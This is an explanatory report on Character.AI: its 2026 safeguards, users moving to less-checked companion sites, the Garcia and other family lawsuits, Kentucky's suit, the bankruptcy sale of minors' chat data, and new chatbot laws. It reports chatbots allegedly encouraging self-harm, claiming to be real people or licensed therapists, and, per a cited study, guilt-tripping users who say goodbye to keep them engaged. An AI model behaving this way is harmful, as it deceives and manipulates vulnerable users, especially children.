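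Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that in 2026 Character.AI announced better routes to mental-health support, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users. The company also told eSafety about a sentiment-analysis tool, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. Such a tool could detect distress that a keyword list misses. It might miss the warm but harmful replies that Juneja and Lomidze found, because those replies have a positive tone. No published test has measured the effect these safeguards had before the company filed for bankruptcy in October.

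### Where the users went

Some users who left Character.AI moved to sites with fewer checks. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026) reviewed dozens of companion and role-play platforms and interviewed four developers. After the ban on teenagers' chats, many teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, and small developers advertised to them there. Dennis Colley, who launched a site called HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it" and that his core users were roughly 16 to 25.

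Many of the sites required only a ticked box as proof of age. The Bureau found characters on them built around incest, coercion and self-harm, including a popular one presented as someone looking for a suicide partner. One platform, OpenCharacter, let users connect their own models, including versions without safety training.

It is unclear how many users moved. Seewa AI, which one man built in three weeks, had nearly 400 users. OpenCharacter had 100,000, according to its founder, but it kept no data on their ages. Both numbers are small compared with the roughly two million people affected by Character.AI's ban, many of whom may have stopped using companion chatbots. The ban could therefore have reduced total harm while leaving a smaller group worse off.

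These developers earn more when users stay longer and pay. Minh Luong, who built OpenCharacter, said the aim was to "just maximise engagement", and that his most active 1% of users spent three to four hours a day on the site. Seewa AI limited free messages and automatically sent users who had been silent for several days emails written as if the character missed them. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app with his wife and reviews flagged chats himself, said that stronger age checks would drive users away.

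Larger companies have similar incentives. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied 1,200 goodbyes on six of the most downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI and Chai. In 37.4% of them, the chatbot answered with some form of emotional manipulation, such as guilt. In a follow-up study, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Character.AI ended its teenage chats only after lawsuits, press investigations and questions from regulators. The Bureau found that most small sites face little or no scrutiny.

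## Who has been held responsible, and on what legal grounds?

No court has yet decided whether Character.AI is liable for what its chatbots told users. Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, produced the most important ruling so far but ended in a settlement.

Responsibility for a harmful chat is hard to assign because a user writes the character, but the company's model generates the replies, and the company publishes the character and may recommend it. A platform can argue that the law protects it as a host of other people's content, that the replies are free speech, or that a chatbot isn't a product. Character.AI made the last two arguments in the Garcia lawsuit.

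### Immunity for users' content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally can't sue a forum over a user's defamatory post. The immunity does not cover content that the service helped create.

A character's name, greeting and definition are the creator's words, so a platform has a strong claim to immunity under Section 230 for hosting them. Its claim is weaker for the character's replies, because the company's own model writes them. Replies sometimes include made-up details that are not in the character's profile, and it would be hard to call those the creator's content, even if the platform argued that the model only follows the creator's instructions and the other user's messages. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have said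 that it does not protect the output of generative AI.

In the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway's summary of the defences in the Garcia case does not include Section 230. The company may have thought that defence too weak, since it would have had to argue that other people were responsible for its model's replies. But Garcia alleged that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

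### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Setzer started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, but also to one presented as a licensed therapist. According to his mother's complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, and some of the conversations were sexual. He died by suicide on 28 February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

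Garcia sued the company, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her claims included negligence, product liability, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. The defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case, and she ruled on 21 May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish what had happened or why Setzer died.

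Character.AI's broadest defence was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim, because users had a right to receive the chatbots' words. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the think tank AEI, finds much precedent supporting the company. Courts have repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed media companies' speech for a suicide or a killing.

Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to challenge a law on behalf of its young male customers. But she said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court protects because games communicate ideas, and Conway asked how the two were alike. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked in a 2024 case whether any human makes an expressive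 choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts to remove.

Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. This left the question open, and the company could have argued it again later in the case. Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that she had said the company's language models were not speech.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls Conway's analysis in the ruling cursory and notes that defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately. Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the company claimed its listeners' rights in its defence, but that its own role under the First Amendment was unclear if it didn't also claim to be the publisher.

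Conway's ruling deals only with the model's output. User-made characters make the free-speech question harder because a person writes each character's definition, and writing a villain in a definition expresses ideas as much as writing one in a novel does. A court could therefore protect the definition and still allow claims over the replies. An order to filter replies would then be easier to defend than an order to delete characters.

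### A product, but only in part

Under Florida law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Character.AI argued that this rule did not apply because its app was a service. Courts also generally refuse to treat words, images and ideas as products. They had rejected product liability claims against the makers of games that had allegedly inspired killings.

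Conway separated Garcia's complaints about content (the sexual messages and the remarks about suicide) from her complaints about design. The design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked ways to report problems, gave characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from design defects. The law firm Winston & Strawn reads the decision the same way in *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*.

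On this reasoning, it did not matter who had written the *Game of Thrones* characters. A family could bring a product claim over a missing age check or, probably, a weak output filter. A claim over the platform's hosting of a character that glorified a murderer would be harder to win, because the complaint would be about the ideas in the profile.

Negligence may be a broader basis for liability. A duty to prevent someone's suicide usually depends on physical custody, and Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of her son. Conway still found a duty, because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk. A similar argument could apply to a harmful public character, since the platform can read the character's definition and remove it.

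Garcia's claim of deceptive trade practices also survived. She had alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that some presented themselves as mental-health professionals. She did not specifically allege that her son believed the therapist character was licensed, so Conway relied on the allegation that he believed the characters were real.

### Google and the founders

Google said it was only an investor and service supplier, and had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged much closer involvement. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA, at Google, and Garcia said the model behind Character.AI was first built there too. Google later supplied the computing power, and in August 2024 it agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the technology and rehired both founders.

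Conway allowed two theories of liability against Google to proceed. The first was that Google made a defective component, and the second was that it knowingly helped another company cause harm. The second requires actual knowledge, so ignoring warning signs isn't enough. Conway thought Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models could support an inference that it knew.

The judge did not decide whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that point and let the founders raise the objection again after 90 days. Futurism reported that the defendants' one clear success was the dismissal of the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

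The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. According to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), the case was over by the end of October. The settlement did not resolve whether the chatbots had caused Setzer's death or whether any defendant was liable. Other plaintiffs can still use the reasoning in Conway's ruling, but it is an early decision by one trial judge and does not bind other courts.

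### The other families

Families in Texas, Colorado and New York brought similar suits and also agreed to settle in January 2026. In the Texas case, filed in December 2024, two families alleged that chatbots had shown sexual content to a young girl and encouraged a 17-year-old boy to harm himself and turn against his parents. In Colorado, the parents of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide at 13, alleged that she had told a character about her suicidal thoughts and that the app did nothing to get her help.

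Some of these allegations concern the characters, such as their resemblance to figures from children's fiction. Most concern the product: weak age checks, no effective response to a child in crisis, and a design meant to keep children talking. Like Garcia, the families sued the companies and the founders, not the users who had written the characters. Creators are unlikely defendants because they are often anonymous and rarely have money to pay damages.

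### Kentucky's lawsuit

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, accused Character.AI of preying on children and leading them to self-harm. State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats* reports that the state also sued the company's founders and is seeking civil penalties and a court order against the company's practices.

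Kentucky alleges that the platform had no meaningful age verification or effective chat filters, so children saw sexually explicit material and content about substance abuse, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. The state also alleges that the company misled parents about the risks. Jones reports that Kentucky accuses the company of using children's emotional disclosures to improve its model, hiding this, and failing to get parents' consent for users under 13.

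Kentucky would have to prove these allegations. Giella reports that Character.AI had ended open-ended chat for minors before the state sued, a step the company described as more conservative than its peers' policies. That step would not be a defense to a claim about earlier years, but it could affect what a court orders the company to change.

Proving that a chatbot caused a particular death is one of the hardest problems in the family cases. Kentucky need not prove this, because a consumer-protection suit depends mainly on what a company did and what it told the public. Kentucky's suit also focuses on the service as a whole. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) identifies human-like design and inadequate safeguards as the core of the complaint.

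### The bankruptcy sale

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, which allows it to keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. The filing pauses most private lawsuits against the company. States can generally continue to enforce their consumer-protection laws against it, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy process.

Disney, whose complaint had led Character.AI to remove film characters a year earlier, offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC made the opening bid for the platform itself, offering $10 million in cash and agreeing to take on some liabilities. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs was one day old when Character.AI selected it, and that Character.AI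 asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential.

The sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Many of these conversations were about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts, and the company had assigned risk scores to users it flagged. Garcia (2025) had warned the US Senate that chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

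The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in November, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) gives their arguments. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or delete data at users' request, and could pass the data on. Yet Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. The states wanted the court to reject the bidder and exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

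In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. The standard contract that the company then filed included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The judge had also indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won its licence for $20 million. The court still has to approve both deals at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company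 expects to complete them around 31 December.

The company also said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. This only partly meets one of the states' main demands, because children who gave a false birth date have adult accounts, and some users who chatted as minors have since turned 18. The buyer would also get the AI models, which may have been trained on minors' chats. Jones wants the court to pause the sale until it knows how the company built the models, and cites earlier cases in which the Federal Trade Commission required companies to destroy models made with improperly obtained data.

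### What happens to moderation after the sale

Character.AI's new owner will have to obey whatever laws apply to companion chatbot platforms, but it may not inherit liability for past harm. Character.AI said in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. People harmed before the sale might then have to seek compensation from what remains of the old company.

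Voluntary safeguards are the most exposed. Character.AI chose to expand its blocklists and end open-ended chat for minors, and a new owner could drop these measures unless a law or the court's order requires them. The Illinois Attorney General said that the contract, as it stood in November, required Smirks and Pangs to hire only Character.AI's top lawyer, so none of the platform's moderators was guaranteed a job. Privacy promises would end when the sale closed, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

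Character.AI says that the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards, but it has announced no specific commitments on staff, filters or review of characters. Adult users' accounts and chats will move to the new owner, as will existing characters, including any that break the rules but escaped earlier checks. According to Hong, the states argued in their filing that nobody can transfer the platform without the safeguards required by consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws. If the judge agrees, he could require those safeguards in the order approving the sale.

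### Rules that reach user-made characters

Most of the new rules deal with what chatbots say or how platforms treat minors, and few deal with the characters that users publish.

| Rule | Status | What it mainly governs |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Replies |
| California's Senate Bill 243 | In force since January 2026 | Replies, with extra rules for known minors |
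| Washington's House Bill 2225 | Due on 1 January 2027 | Replies, and design for minors |
| Kids Online Safety Act (US) | Proposed | Design of features that minors use |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | In force | Shared characters, their replies and children's access |

The New York and California laws require companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, California also requires it to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation of the California law can sue. Neither law requires a platform to check a character before publishing it.

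Washington's law is one of several state chatbot laws due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after Character.AI expects its sale to close. It also limits manipulative techniques that keep minors talking. Those limits would cover some of the emotional pressure that De Freitas of Harvard found when users said goodbye, regardless of which character applied it.

The version of the Kids Online Safety Act that US senators reintroduced in 2025 contains a broader duty of care. Platforms would have to take reasonable care in designing their features to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and suicidal behaviour. That duty could cover recommendations, including the homepage that suggested school-shooter characters to Futurism's 14-year-old decoy. But the bill was written mainly for social media, and companies could dispute whether it covers companion chatbot platforms.

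In Britain, hosting user-made characters makes a platform subject to the law instead of helping to shield it. After the reports about characters imitating Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey, the regulator Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers chatbots that users create and share, and treats their output as user-generated content. Platforms must deal with illegal content and protect children from material that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

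The Act has two important gaps. It may not cover a companion app whose users can't share characters or chats, even if the app's replies are just as harmful. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. That would not close the second gap, which is that the Act does not generally require platforms to remove legal content for adult users, and a character that glorifies a mass killer or praises extreme dieting can be legal.
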